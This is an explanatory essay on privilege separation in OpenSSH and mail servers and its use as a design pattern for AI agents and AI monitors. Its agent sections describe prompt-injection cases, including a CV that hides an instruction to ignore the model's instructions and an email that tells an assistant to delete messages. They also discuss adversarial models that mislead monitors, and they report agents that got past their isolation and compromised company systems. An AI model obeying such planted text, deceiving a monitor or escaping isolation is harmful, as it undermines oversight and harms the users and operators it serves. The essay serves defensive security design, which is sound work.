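# Privilege separation as a design pattern for trusted AI monitors and planners

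## What is privilege separation, and why would AI oversight need it?

Privilege separation is a computer security technique that splits a program in two. A small part holds special powers, such as access to secret keys or the right to log a user in. The rest runs without those powers and must send the small part a request when it needs them. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, described the technique as a general method and applied it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers over a network. Mail servers and web browsers use versions of the same split. Designers of AI systems have recently adopted it too, because an AI agent often reads text from strangers while able to send email, run commands or make payments.

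### One program that reads strangers' data and holds full power

A login server accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, so much of its code only interprets bytes that strangers have sent. The same server must also do things that ordinary programs may not, such as using the machine's private key whenever the two ends of a connection renew their encryption, and opening a new terminal when a user requests one. Either task can come up at any point in a session, as Provos and colleagues explain, so a server written as one piece keeps its special privileges for as long as it runs.

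Those powers are coarse. Unix, the family of operating systems on which OpenSSH was developed, mainly distinguishes the superuser, an account that may do anything on the machine, from everybody else. The operating system also grants powers to a running program as a whole, without checking which lines of its code are making a request.

Suppose that, through a single mistake, the code that reads incoming messages copies them into memory without checking that they fit. An overlong message then spills into neighbouring memory, and a skilled attacker can sometimes use this to make the program run instructions of their choosing. Those instructions run with the superuser's powers, so the attacker can read every file and install any software without a password or ever logging in. The bug has nothing to do with keys or terminals, but it gives the attacker these powers because the message-reading code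 runs in the same process as the code that needs them.

Careful programming reduces the number of such mistakes, but Provos and colleagues consider some inevitable in any complex application, and third-party libraries add more. Designers who use privilege separation assume that the message-reading code will eventually fail, and they try to limit the damage. Ideally, an attacker who exploits the bug breaks only their own connection.

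### Least privilege, isolation and the interface

Privilege separation applies an older principle, least privilege, inside a single program. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) proposed that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. The same paper lists "separation of privilege", which is a different principle despite the similar name. It requires two keys to open a lock, as on a bank's safe-deposit box.

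Privilege separation requires a barrier that hijacked code cannot cross. On Unix this is usually process isolation. A process is a running program with its own area of memory, and the operating system stops it from tampering with the memory of unrelated processes. A separated login server therefore runs as at least two processes, an unprivileged one that handles the network and a privileged one that waits for requests. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process gets only its powers, which are close to none.

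The unprivileged process still needs the privileged one to do things for it, so the design must include an interface, meaning the complete set of messages and shared data that can pass between two components. Provos and colleagues warn that an attacker who already controls the unprivileged side can attack this interface next. For example, a server has to sign data with its private key to prove its identity. A careless interface would return the key itself on request. A better one accepts a request for a signature and returns only the signature. The attacker may still get something signed, within whatever limits the privileged process enforces, but cannot take the key. A flaw that lets one component harm another through the messages or data they exchange is an interface vulnerability.

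The privileged process and the mechanism that isolates it belong to the trusted computing base, which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. "Trusted" here means relied upon, whether or not that reliance is wise. For the login server, the base includes the privileged process, the core of the operating system that keeps processes apart, and the processor. Privilege separation removes the network-handling code from the base. That leaves much less code whose failure would be disastrous, and auditors can focus on that code.

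### The confused deputy

Isolation doesn't help when a privileged component does the wrong thing on request. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the classic example, a story Hardy calls "nearly true". Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so it gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX, where the statistics file was. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the output overwrote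 the billing records.

The fault is hard to locate. Hardy observes that the code that wrote the output was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Rejecting the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files in the directory exposed, and rejecting the whole directory would block any users with a legitimate reason to write there. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with both the user's authority and its own, and had no way to indicate which one a particular write should use. Tymshare added a system call for switching between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies a file and authorises its use. A user would then have to supply a ticket for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no ticket for it.

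A confused deputy is a component that someone induces to use its legitimate power on behalf of a person who lacks that power. The privileged process in every privilege-separated program could become one, because it exists to act on requests from a component that an attacker may control.

### Three trust models

Designs also differ in which side they protect. In *SoK*, Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2024) surveyed software compartmentalization, the wider practice of dividing programs into parts with limited powers. They concluded that every arrangement they studied combines three trust models.

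- **Sandbox.** The designer distrusts one part and takes away its powers to protect the rest. A web server might do this to the code that parses incoming requests.
- **Safebox.** One part holds something precious, and the designer takes away everyone else's access to it. A cryptographic key can sit in a compartment of its own, so that a bug elsewhere in the program does not expose it.
- **Mutual distrust.** Neither side gets power over the other. A web server might run a separate worker for each customer, so that a customer who hijacks one worker gains nothing over the next.

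Lefeuvre and colleagues class the privilege separation of Provos and colleagues as a sandbox design. They add that a key problem in any of the three models is validating what crosses the boundary, and that doing this badly can cause problems such as confused deputies. People who propose to "sandbox" an AI model can easily overlook this. A sandbox limits what the model can access, but someone or something outside still has to read the model's output and perhaps act on it.

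### Agents, planners and AI monitors

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. By itself it can only produce text. It becomes an agent when other software turns some of that text into actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models that operate computer systems for a user "by repeatedly calling tools in a loop".

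*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the loop, which is simple. The developer instructs the model to output a line in a set format whenever it needs to take an action, such as searching the user's email. Ordinary code scans the output for that format, runs the search, and puts the results into the model's next prompt. The model then produces its next line, which may request another action.

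The planner is the component that decides which actions an agent takes. In the simplest agents, a single model plans and also reads every email, web page and file that the tools return. Like a login server without privilege separation, this model handles input from untrusted sources while holding all the privileges.

Prompt injection exploits that position. An outsider places text in the agent's input, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. In Willison's example, an assistant receives an email containing an instruction to delete all of the user's messages. The email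 is more dangerous than the CV because the assistant may well be able to delete them.

Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can stop it with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from treating the user's text as a command. David C argues that LLMs have no equivalent defence, because they take in instructions and data as one stream of tokens and draw no inherent distinction between them. He suggests viewing an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could change its system so that the compiler used the right authority, but David C doubts that anyone can remove the confusion from an LLM. He recommends safeguards outside the model that limit what the whole system can do.

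One such outside check is an AI monitor, a model or classifier that judges another model's proposed actions or outputs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, letting safe ones proceed and blocking risky ones. A December 2025 Google post on Chrome describes a separate model that vets the browsing agent's actions and has no contact with untrusted content. An AI monitor has the weaknesses of an LLM, so it is not the kind of non-LLM limit that David C puts first.

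An AI monitor has authority because its approval lets an action run, but the material it judges comes from the model it is checking. A planner that depends on a summary of a stranger's email has a similar problem. In each case, a component with authority must use the output of one that cannot be trusted. The privileged half of a login server has had to do the same for more than twenty years. The boundary between the two components must let through enough information for the privileged one to work on, but it offers no protection if it lets everything through.

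AI designers now use this older security vocabulary. Willison proposed pairing a "privileged" model with a "quarantined" one that reads untrusted text and cannot call tools, and *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) describes its two-agent arrangement as a privilege separation design. It is less clear how far the analogy holds. The privileged process of a login server is ordinary code that people can inspect and, at least in principle, verify. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that putting an LLM inside the trusted computing base makes the base probabilistic. If a check correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found broad agreement among respondents to a US government consultation on agent security that established principles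 still matter and need adapting.

### Two reasons to distrust a model

A model's output may be unreliable because outside text misled the model, or because the model itself behaves badly. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a consultation notice from the US standards agency NIST, lists attacks through hostile data, such as prompt injection, separately from the risk that an uncompromised model does harm. One example of the second risk is specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal in a way its designers did not want. Anthropic has described milder cases in which its coding agent took initiative that the user had not intended. The notice also covers models with deliberately planted backdoors. An outsider may be to blame for those, but the damage is inside the model before it reads any outside text, so a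 component that has to use the output should treat them as bad behaviour.

Some defences work the same way against outside attackers and against a model pursuing its own objective. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, argues for treating the model as untrusted and enforcing rules on its actions regardless of why it attempts a forbidden one. A rule against a payment, for example, blocks it whether a web page or the model's own objective led to the attempt. The paper's case studies mostly concern outside attackers, but it also cites an incident involving agents under internal evaluation with reduced safeguards. The agents got past their isolation and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

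How well other defences work depends on the cause of the misbehaviour. Keeping untrusted text away from the planner is a promising answer to prompt injection, but it does little about a planner that would misbehave anyway. A misbehaving model may also be harder to stop, since it can see the task and tools and writes every message that the AI monitor reads, whereas the author of a malicious web page usually has to guess most of these details. *Kairos* (2026), a design for checking an agent's actions at the edge of its isolated environment, assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial and may try to mislead the monitor about what an action is for. Evidence that a design stops prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that it would contain an adversarial model.

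### Three meanings of "monitor"

"Monitor" means different things in *Kairos*, OpenSSH and AI oversight, so the claim that "the monitor approved the request" carries very different weight depending on which kind is meant. OpenSSH's monitor process is the privileged half of the program. It checks requests and then carries them out itself, so it holds the powers an attacker wants. An AI monitor produces a judgement, typically a score or a verdict, and other software acts on it. *Kairos* draws on an older idea from security theory, the reference monitor, which permits or refuses each action according to a policy. Traditionally, a reference monitor must resist tampering, no action may bypass it, and it must be small enough for people to validate. A designer can protect an AI monitor from tampering and place it where no action bypasses it, but a large language model is too big to meet the third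 requirement.

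## What did privilege separation in OpenSSH stop, and where did it fail?

OpenSSH had used privilege separation by default for almost 15 years when *release 7.5* made it mandatory in 2017. It kept several serious bugs from giving attackers superuser powers. It failed mainly at the interface between the privileged and unprivileged processes, and in code that still ran with full privilege.

### One login, step by step

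When a connection arrives, the OpenSSH server, sshd, starts a monitor process for it that keeps superuser powers. The monitor process starts a child process, which gives up its privileges before it reads anything from the network. The child makes an empty directory the root of its file system, so it has no files to open and cannot create any, and then switches to an account that nothing else uses. It then handles all the network traffic, while the monitor process waits for the child's requests on a private channel.

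Provos and colleagues model the monitor process as a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a fixed set of states. The state depends on how far the login has progressed, and it determines which requests the monitor process accepts.

| Stage of the login | What the child may request | What the monitor process returns |
|---|---|---|
| Key exchange | Suitable numbers for agreeing on an encryption key; a signature that proves the server's identity | The numbers; the signature |
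| Naming the user | A check that this username exists and may log in | Yes or no (it also stores the name) |
| Authentication | A check of a password, or of a public key and the user's signature | Yes or no |
| After login | A signature when the two ends renew their keys; a new terminal | The signature; a handle to the open terminal |

The child may make each request in the first two rows only once before login. It can send a username only after the key exchange is over, and request a password check only after sending the username. Provos and colleagues kept the list short so that an attacker who takes over the child has few requests to use.

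The child receives a signature but never the server's private key. The signature covers a hash, a short digest of everything the client and server have exchanged so far. An attacker who stole the key could impersonate the server until an administrator replaced it, whereas a signature is good for only one exchange. A hijacked child could still submit a false hash, because the monitor process does not see the network traffic and cannot recompute the hash. The limit on the number of signatures therefore matters. OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) tightened one such limit by allowing each of the server's keys only one signature when a client asks the server to prove that it holds them.

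If the child sends a request that the current state does not permit, the monitor process terminates. A working child never sends such a request, so an invalid one means that the child has a bug or that somebody has hijacked it. Each connection has its own monitor process, so terminating one does not interrupt other users' sessions. An attacker who controls the child can no longer get anything done through it and has to start again with a new connection.

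Most of these requests are questions with short answers, but two steps are harder. One is creating a terminal, which requires superuser privileges. The monitor process opens the terminal and passes the child a file descriptor, which is a handle to the open terminal. The child can use that terminal but cannot open another itself.

The other hard step is the login. Once the user has authenticated, the child should run with that user's privileges, but Unix has no portable way for an ordinary process to change its account. The child therefore exports the connection's state, including encryption keys, message counters and buffered data, and exits. The monitor process starts a new child, which switches to the user's account and loads the saved state. Because the new child unpacks most of this data, corrupt data cannot harm the monitor process.

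Provos and colleagues call exporting state "messy", and compression was the worst part. The zlib compression library builds up a dictionary during the connection and scatters it across memory, so they placed it in memory that both processes shared. This shared memory later caused trouble. They also considered a three-process design in which the first child would keep running after login, avoiding the need to export state or share memory. They rejected it because it would slow the server down, add a process to every login and improve security only slightly.

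### What the split cost and how much code it covered

Provos and colleagues counted about 26,000 lines of server code, including third-party libraries. After the split, 67.7% of those lines ran without privilege, compared with about 75% of OpenSSH's own code. The overall share was lower because more than half of the cryptographic library code had to run with privilege. The monitor code was 900 lines, about 3.5% of the total, and the child's side of the interface was another 1,056 lines.

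Provos and colleagues changed only about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 existing lines, often just by wrapping a function call so that the monitor process would carry it out. They added about 3,000 lines for the monitor process and for packing data to send between processes. They also reported that the work improved the existing code, because they had to give several subsystems cleaner interfaces before they could separate them.

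Users would not have noticed a difference in speed. On a laptop of the time, a login with compression took 0.775 seconds before the split and 0.777 seconds after it. Without compression, the times were 0.767 and 0.774 seconds. Transfers of a 10-megabyte file slowed by well under 1%. All these differences were smaller than the measurement error Provos and colleagues reported. They were not surprised, since the two processes never exchange large amounts of data.

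### Five bugs that the split would have contained

Provos and colleagues looked at five bugs in OpenSSH or its libraries to see whether privilege separation would have helped. Each bug could give an attacker superuser powers in a server without privilege separation, and all five were in code that the design moves to an unprivileged process.

- An integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, affected a function that processes network packets. The attacker did not need to log in.
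- The code for channels, the separate streams of data inside one connection, was off by one in a calculation. Only a logged-in user could exploit this.
- The zlib library had a memory error that an attacker might have exploited without logging in.
- The code that passes on tickets from Kerberos, a network login system, had a bug that a logged-in user could exploit.
- The code for challenge-response login, in which the server sends a challenge that the user must answer correctly, had a bug that needed no login.

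The zlib bug is a good argument for privilege separation because no audit of OpenSSH's own source code could have found it. The Kerberos and challenge-response bugs are stronger evidence. Provos and colleagues report that some of the bugs were unknown when they built the split, so they could not have designed the defence around those bugs. The public advisory on the challenge-response bug listed privilege separation as a solution.

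In these cases the attacker would still have taken over the child. Before login, the child has no access to files, and after login it has the powers the user already had. This is much less than superuser access, but Provos and colleagues note that a hijacked child could still open network connections from the server, which might let it abuse other machines that trust the server's address. It could also gather information about the system or use up its resources. They suggested adding a sandbox to further restrict the system calls the child can make, and OpenSSH turned one on by default around 2012.

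### Does each line of code carry the same risk?

Provos and colleagues estimated from their line count that two thirds of future bugs would not give an attacker extra privileges. They called this a "back of the envelope analysis", and it assumes that a bug is about equally likely in any line of code.

Five bugs are too few to show whether that assumption is right. If each bug independently has a 67.7% chance of being in the unprivileged part, the chance that all five are there is 0.677⁵, or about 14%, which is not low enough to reject the assumption. The result would be more likely if bugs cluster in code that handles network data. The five bugs are also not a random sample, because somebody had to find and report each one, and people who look for ways to break into a server probably start with the code that strangers can reach.

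Privilege separation should contain more than two thirds of the bugs that outsiders can exploit directly, even if bugs are spread evenly through the code. An attacker on the network can send malformed data to the code that parses messages, but has no direct way to reach much of the rest. Privilege separation takes privilege away from that parsing code.

An attacker who controls the child can send requests straight to the monitor process. The monitor and interface code together make up only about 7.5% of the lines, but a bug in one of the request handlers could undo the whole separation. The estimate gives a line of that code the same weight as any other, and it describes the code at only one point in time. OpenSSH's developers extended the interface the same year the paper appeared, and the extension introduced two flaws.

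### Two flaws that lasted from 2003 to 2015

Many Unix systems authenticate users through Pluggable Authentication Modules (PAM), a framework that lets an administrator choose how logins work. The portable version of OpenSSH, which runs on systems other than its native OpenBSD, supports PAM by adding six request types to the monitor process's table. Jodeit (2015), in *CVE request*, traced two previously unreported flaws in this code to a 2003 merge from FreeBSD, another Unix system.

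The first flaw concerned the username. As in the original design, the monitor process looked up the user early in the login and stored both the name and the matching account record. When PAM authentication began, the child sent the name again, and the monitor process replaced the stored name but not the account record. PAM then checked the password for the user named in the second message, but the login went to the account from the first.

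An uncompromised child process sends the same name both times, so the flaw caused no visible problem. The code had no protection against a child that sent two different names. Blue Frost Security's *BFS-SA-2015-002* (2015) explains that an attacker who had hijacked the child and had any valid account on the machine could log in as anyone, including the superuser. The monitor would act as a confused deputy, checking one person's password and giving the session to another. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the second copy of the name, so the monitor now relies on the name it has already checked.

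The second flaw was that the monitor process did not enforce the order of PAM requests. One request, meant to come last, made the monitor process discard its record of the authentication attempt. The child could send this request only once, which prevented the monitor process from discarding the same record twice, but it could then send other PAM requests that used the record. The monitor process would then use memory it had already released, an error called use-after-free. After the repair, the monitor process also clears its reference to the record when it discards it.

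Blue Frost Security found no useful way to exploit the second flaw, most likely because a separate rule in the monitor process limited which requests could complete a login. The researchers did not rule out that someone more creative would succeed.

Provos and colleagues had built the design around a strict order of requests, but this did not prevent either flaw. Their state machine controlled the main stages of a login, but it depended on the rules that programmers wrote for each new request. The PAM code limited how often the discard request could arrive, but not what could follow it. Jodeit found that the PAM requests remained available whenever PAM was on, even if the administrator had disabled the login methods that used them. At least the use-after-free was still reachable in that case.

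Both flaws were useful only to an attacker who already controlled the child process, so they were less urgent than a bug that gives an outsider direct access. But privilege separation exists for the case where an attacker already controls the child. MITRE's *CVE request* (2015) treated the flaws as vulnerabilities in their own right and assigned them CVE-2015-6563 and CVE-2015-6564. MITRE noted that an attacker might gain the child's account without any bug in OpenSSH, for example through an administrator's mistake. OpenSSH released the fixes one day after Blue Frost Security reported the flaws.

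### Other trouble between the two processes

OpenSSH had a flaw at this boundary before those of 2015. Its *release 4.5* fixed a bug in 2006 that weakened the monitor process's verification of successful logins. OpenPKG (2006), a software distributor, attributed the bug to incorrect checking for bad signatures. The developers knew of no way to exploit it without a further vulnerability. Even so, verifying logins is one of the monitor's main jobs, and isolation doesn't help if the monitor verifies them incorrectly.

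In 2016, OpenSSH's *release 7.4* removed support for compression before login because a hijacked child process might have used the memory shared for compression to attack the monitor process. The code that managed this memory checked that each access stayed within bounds, but some compilers could remove the check while optimising the program for speed. The code was also reachable when compression before login was off. The feature had required the two processes to share far more than short requests and answers, and the developers evidently decided that it was not worth the risk. The following year, *release 7.6* also stopped relying on memory addresses shared between the monitor and the child.

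OpenSSH's *release 10.3* (2026) fixed a problem similar to the duplicate username. If a PAM module changed the username partway through a login, PAM could continue with one name while the rest of sshd used another. This bug involved an unusual PAM module and did not depend on a hijacked child, but the program again had two records of who was logging in and did not ensure that they agreed.

### regreSSHion: a bug on the privileged side

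In July 2024 the security company Qualys disclosed regreSSHion (CVE-2024-6387), the best-known recent OpenSSH vulnerability, which let an attacker run code as the superuser without logging in. It did not involve the interface. Qualys' *The regreSSHion Bug* describes it as the first vulnerability of this severity in OpenSSH in nearly two decades.

The bug was in the code that disconnects people who take too long to log in. When the time runs out, the operating system interrupts sshd at whatever point it has reached and runs a short routine to close the connection. If the interruption comes while sshd is rearranging its memory, and the routine also tries to allocate memory, sshd's memory can be corrupted. OpenSSH's routine wrote a log message, which could allocate memory on Linux systems that use glibc, the most common version of the standard C library.

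Developers had already fixed this mistake in 2006, but a later change accidentally removed the protection and left versions 8.5p1 to 9.7p1 vulnerable. Version 9.8 repaired the bug. In its release notes, OpenSSH (2024) reported that a successful attack on a 32-bit Linux system took six to eight hours of continuous connections on average under laboratory conditions. Nobody had yet demonstrated an attack on 64-bit systems, though the developers believed it was possible. OpenBSD was not vulnerable, because it used a safer logging function that its developers had written in 2001.

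Privilege separation did not stop regreSSHion because the vulnerable routine ran in the privileged process, outside the sandbox. By the original line count, almost a third of the code kept full privilege, and regreSSHion shows how much damage a single bug in that part can do. Counting lines probably would not have flagged the bug. The routine wrote a log message and closed the connection, and it became dangerous when somebody removed a safeguard.

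A closely related bug in the child process shows how much the split matters when it does apply. While reviewing the regreSSHion findings, Solar Designer (2024), in *CVE-2024-6387*, noticed that the child's timeout routine might have a similar problem. OpenSSH's own version was safe in practice, but audit-log code that Red Hat had added to its version made the routine release memory at the wrong moment. Miller (2024), an OpenSSH developer, complained in *CVE-2024-6387* that the public description attributed the flaw to OpenSSH, when it affected only Red Hat's versions and others using the same patch.

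The resulting vulnerability, CVE-2024-6409, might also let an attacker run code without logging in. But the code would run in the child with reduced privileges, so Solar Designer rated the immediate impact as lower than regreSSHion's. The two bugs are close to a natural experiment, since the same type of mistake occurred on both sides of the boundary. The comparison is imperfect because nobody had tried to exploit the bug in the child, and Solar Designer warned that it might be the easier one to exploit on some systems. One of the two temporary workarounds for regreSSHion also didn't fully protect against CVE-2024-6409.

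In 2021 the developers learned that the child's timeout routine could violate the rules of its sandbox by trying to write to the log. They stopped the child from logging the timeout, but the same unsafe logging continued in the privileged process, which had no sandbox to reveal it. One of the developers wondered why the problem had not appeared earlier. Solar Designer guesses that the change that produced regreSSHion caused it. If so, the sandbox had exposed a symptom of the bug three years before Qualys found it.

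### Splitting the program into separate binaries

Until 2025 the monitor process and the child that handles a login were two copies of the same program. Unix normally creates a process by copying an existing one, so the child started with a copy of the monitor process's memory and had to erase any secrets in it. The child also contained code that only the monitor process needed. An attacker who studied the child's memory could learn how the monitor process's memory was laid out.

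In 2016 the OpenSSH developers closed a theoretical leak in which fragments of the server's private keys could remain in memory copied to the child processes. According to OpenSSH's *release 7.4*, nobody had observed such a leak with keys of normal size. Still, the child was never supposed to hold the key, and an ordinary memory operation could have exposed parts of it to the child without any request crossing the interface.

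In May 2024, about six weeks before regreSSHion was disclosed, Miller (2024) announced in *Splitting sshd* the first step towards putting privileged and unprivileged code in separate program files, or binaries. One binary, still called sshd, would listen for connections, load the server's keys and limit the number of people trying to log in. A second, sshd-session, would start afresh for each connection and do everything else. Users got the change that July in version 9.8. The listener could now be much smaller because it no longer had to handle the SSH protocol. The same release removed the last way to turn off privilege separation, which already required changing the code.

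At this stage, the monitor process and the child were still copies of each other, as both ran sshd-session. Miller (2024) set out the remaining steps in *Splitting of sshd binaries in 9.8?*. The code that runs before login would move to its own binary, followed by the unprivileged code that runs after login. On systems with PAM, the monitor process would call a separate helper program to handle PAM. After these changes, no process would inherit another's memory, and the processes would share very little code.

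OpenSSH 10.0 (2025) completed the first of those steps with a new binary called sshd-auth. The code that strangers can reach before logging in now has entirely separate memory from the code that handles the rest of the connection. It is also unloaded once login is complete, which saves a little memory.

Separate binaries make it harder to get from a hijacked child to the monitor process, but the monitor keeps all its powers, and privileged code can still contain a bug like regreSSHion. The processes also still have to exchange data. In version 10.4, OpenSSH (2026) tightened the checks on the connection state that its processes pass to one another. This kind of state was awkward to export in the original design.

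### What happens when a safeguard is missing

Version 10.4, released in July 2026, also made it a fatal error for the Linux sandbox to fail to start. The sandbox uses seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which requests a process can make to the operating system, and a setting that stops a process from gaining new privileges when it launches another program. If either was unavailable, sshd used to log an error and carry on, so that the server would work on systems without these features. Anyone who wants to run sshd on such a system now has to disable the sandbox when building the program.

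This is called failing closed, which means stopping when a safeguard does not work instead of continuing without it. Under the old behaviour, the server still accepted logins when the sandbox failed, so an administrator who did not read the log could believe the sandbox was running. The child would still have been confined by its unprivileged account and empty directory. The drawback of the new behaviour is that a server may refuse to work after an update, which could lock administrators out of machines they cannot physically reach.

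A program can fail closed only where the operating system offers the safeguard. OpenSSH (2026) announced in its version 10.6 notes that sshd could no longer use a sandbox when built with the newest macOS development tools. Apple's system had dropped the functions the sandbox relied on, and there was no obvious replacement.

The same release addressed a much older gap. A few systems, such as QNX 6 and SCO OpenServer 5, cannot pass an open file from one process to another, so the monitor process cannot give the child a terminal. Provos and colleagues noted in 2003 that privilege separation must end at login on such systems. The process serving the logged-in user therefore kept superuser powers, and two separate reports in 2026 showed that it could use them to bypass restrictions on that user. OpenSSH disabled the two affected features on those systems and plans to stop supporting the systems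 unless their users help find an alternative.

Privilege separation also depends on software beneath both processes. On 5 November 2026, OpenSSH's *Release Notes* (2026) announced a workaround for a critical flaw that let attackers bypass password checks on some Linux systems without PAM. The affected systems, including Alpine Linux, used musl, a smaller alternative to glibc. The developers placed the root cause outside sshd. An attacker who can bypass the password check doesn't need to hijack the child or attack the interface, because the server grants the login. The developers had learned of the problem only the day before. According to Hansteen's *OpenSSH 10.6p2 released* (2026), Miller explained the haste by pointing to AI agents that had rediscovered other bugs, sometimes within hours.

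## Is it better to reduce privilege or to reduce trusted code?

OpenSSH's designers measured their success partly by how much code ran without privilege. Daniel Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, used to recommend qmail in similar terms but changed his mind. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) calls minimising privilege a "distraction" from reducing bugs, total code and trusted code. Wietse Venema, who wrote the mail server Postfix, and Chris Evans, who wrote the file server vsftpd, expected programmers to keep making mistakes and designed their programs to contain the damage.

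### Bernstein's argument

A mail server accepts messages from the network and local users, then delivers them to mailboxes or forwards them to other servers. In the mid-1990s most of the internet used Sendmail, a large program that ran entirely with superuser powers. Bernstein started qmail in December 1995 because he was sick of Sendmail's security holes. He divided it into small programs that run under several accounts, and only two of the programs run as the superuser. Bernstein wrote in *The qmail security guarantee* that an intruder who controlled the programs that receive, queue and send network mail "still can't take over your system". In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a verifiable security hole in qmail.

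Ten years later, Bernstein concluded that minimising privilege "didn't help at all". He defines a security hole as a feature that violates the user's security requirements, so every security hole is a bug. A computer with 10,000N words of code and one bug in every N words has about 10,000 bugs, many of them presumably security holes. Programmers can reduce the number of holes by lowering the bug rate, writing less code, or arranging for less of the code to be trusted.

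Bernstein credits qmail's record to its low bug rate and small amount of code. Version 1.03 had 124,540 words of code, while the version of Sendmail released a month earlier had 232,188. He knew of four bugs in the 1.0 releases of qmail and considered none of them a security hole. Sendmail's release notes listed hundreds of bugs over a similar period.

Bernstein uses "untrusted" in a stricter sense than most designers, who apply it to any component that an attacker might control. He calls code untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, however badly it behaves, so a component with almost no privilege can still count as trusted.

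Bernstein's example is a helper program that the Netscape browser used to look up the network addresses of websites. In 1996, researchers confined the helper so that it could not read the local disk, which it did not need. An attacker could use a bug later found in the lookup code to take over the helper, change the addresses it gave the browser, and steal the user's web connections. This attack did not require access to the disk, because the browser accepted whatever address it received. As he points out, bugs in the helper needed fixing both before and after the confinement.

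He then applies the same test to qmail. The program that sends mail to other servers, qmail-remote, runs under an account with few powers. An attacker who took over that account could still steal or corrupt all outgoing mail, even if strong cryptography protected every network connection. Bernstein admits that he put none of qmail's code in what he calls an untrusted prison, so a bug anywhere in it could have been a security hole.

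Bernstein's example of really untrusted code is the part of Sendmail that extracts an email address from a message header. In 2003, a bug in this code could give an attacker superuser control. Bernstein suggests running the code in an interpreter that only lets it read one message and print one string. An attacker who hijacks the code can then choose the address it prints, but the sender could already do that by writing a different address in the message.

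The same reasoning applies to a program that converts a JPEG into a plain bitmap. Bernstein would run it under its own temporary account in an empty directory, with a memory limit and no ability to open files or start other programs. Whoever made the image already decides how the picture looks, so hijacking the converter gains them nothing. Ariel Berkman, following Bernstein's suggestions, rebuilt almost all of a Unix picture viewer as a series of such converters.

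Like OpenSSH's child process, this converter runs under a separate account in an empty directory, so Bernstein does use restrictions on privilege. He also requires that each run handle data from only one source, and that this source be entitled to control the result. A mail reader that lists the subjects of many messages does not meet this requirement, because a bug triggered by one message could change the entries for the others. Bernstein recommends processing each message separately and combining the results as late as possible, so that only the code that combines them has to be trusted.

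### How Postfix and vsftpd plan for mistakes

Venema (2009), in *Postfix, past present and future*, is less optimistic about how well people can program. He estimates that he averaged one bug per 1,000 lines before Postfix, and that the industry averages 10 to 20. Fixing bugs one by one removes only a small fraction of them, so he also wants to "limit the impact of program error". In ten of the 13 public Sendmail advisories he lists from 1988 to 2003, the attacker could gain full control of the system.

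According to its architecture overview, Postfix divides the handling of a message among several processes. A process called smtpd receives mail from the network, makes some basic checks, and passes the sender, recipients and text to a process called cleanup. Cleanup adds missing headers, rewrites addresses into a standard form, and saves the message as a file in a queue. The queue manager then passes the message to a delivery process. One type of delivery process sends mail to other servers. Another, called local, writes to users' mailboxes and can run commands that users have chosen for handling their mail.

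Postfix's local delivery program, local, needs special privileges because it acts on behalf of many different users. It can't be reached directly from the network, so an intruder has to break through several other programs first. Postfix's processes are also designed not to trust data they receive from each other. For example, a queue file has no field for telling local to write to a particular file or run a particular command. Local tries to make such decisions from what Postfix's security overview calls "first-hand information". In contrast, the PAM code in OpenSSH's monitor process replaced a username it had already checked with a second copy from the child process.

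Evans built vsftpd to transfer files over FTP, an old internet protocol. Its design document cites OpenBSD as a reason not to rely on auditing alone. OpenBSD's developers audited their code heavily, but their FTP server still had a bug that gave outsiders superuser access. Evans therefore used the same split as OpenSSH, with an unprivileged child process that handles the network and a small privileged parent. The child can see only the FTP file area, and the parent treats every request from the child as untrusted.

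- **Login.** The child sends a username and password. If they are correct, the parent starts a new child with that user's privileges.
- **Change of ownership.** The child can ask the parent to make the superuser the owner of a newly uploaded file. The parent refuses any other new owner, and any file that does not belong to the FTP account.
- **Network socket.** FTP servers are supposed to send data from port 20, which ordinary programs may not use. The parent opens the connection point and passes it to the child.

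The limits on changing ownership keep the parent from becoming a confused deputy. Without them, a hijacked child could use the parent to transfer ownership of other people's files. After login, the parent keeps only the privileges the session still needs. If the session needs none, the parent exits, leaving no part of vsftpd running with privilege.

OpenSSH and vsftpd come closer to Bernstein's standard than a mail server does, because each of their child processes serves a single client. An attacker who takes over the process serving their own session gets little access to anyone else's data. The standard is harder to meet for a mail server, which has to put messages from thousands of strangers through the same queue.

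### The memory limit that qmail relied on

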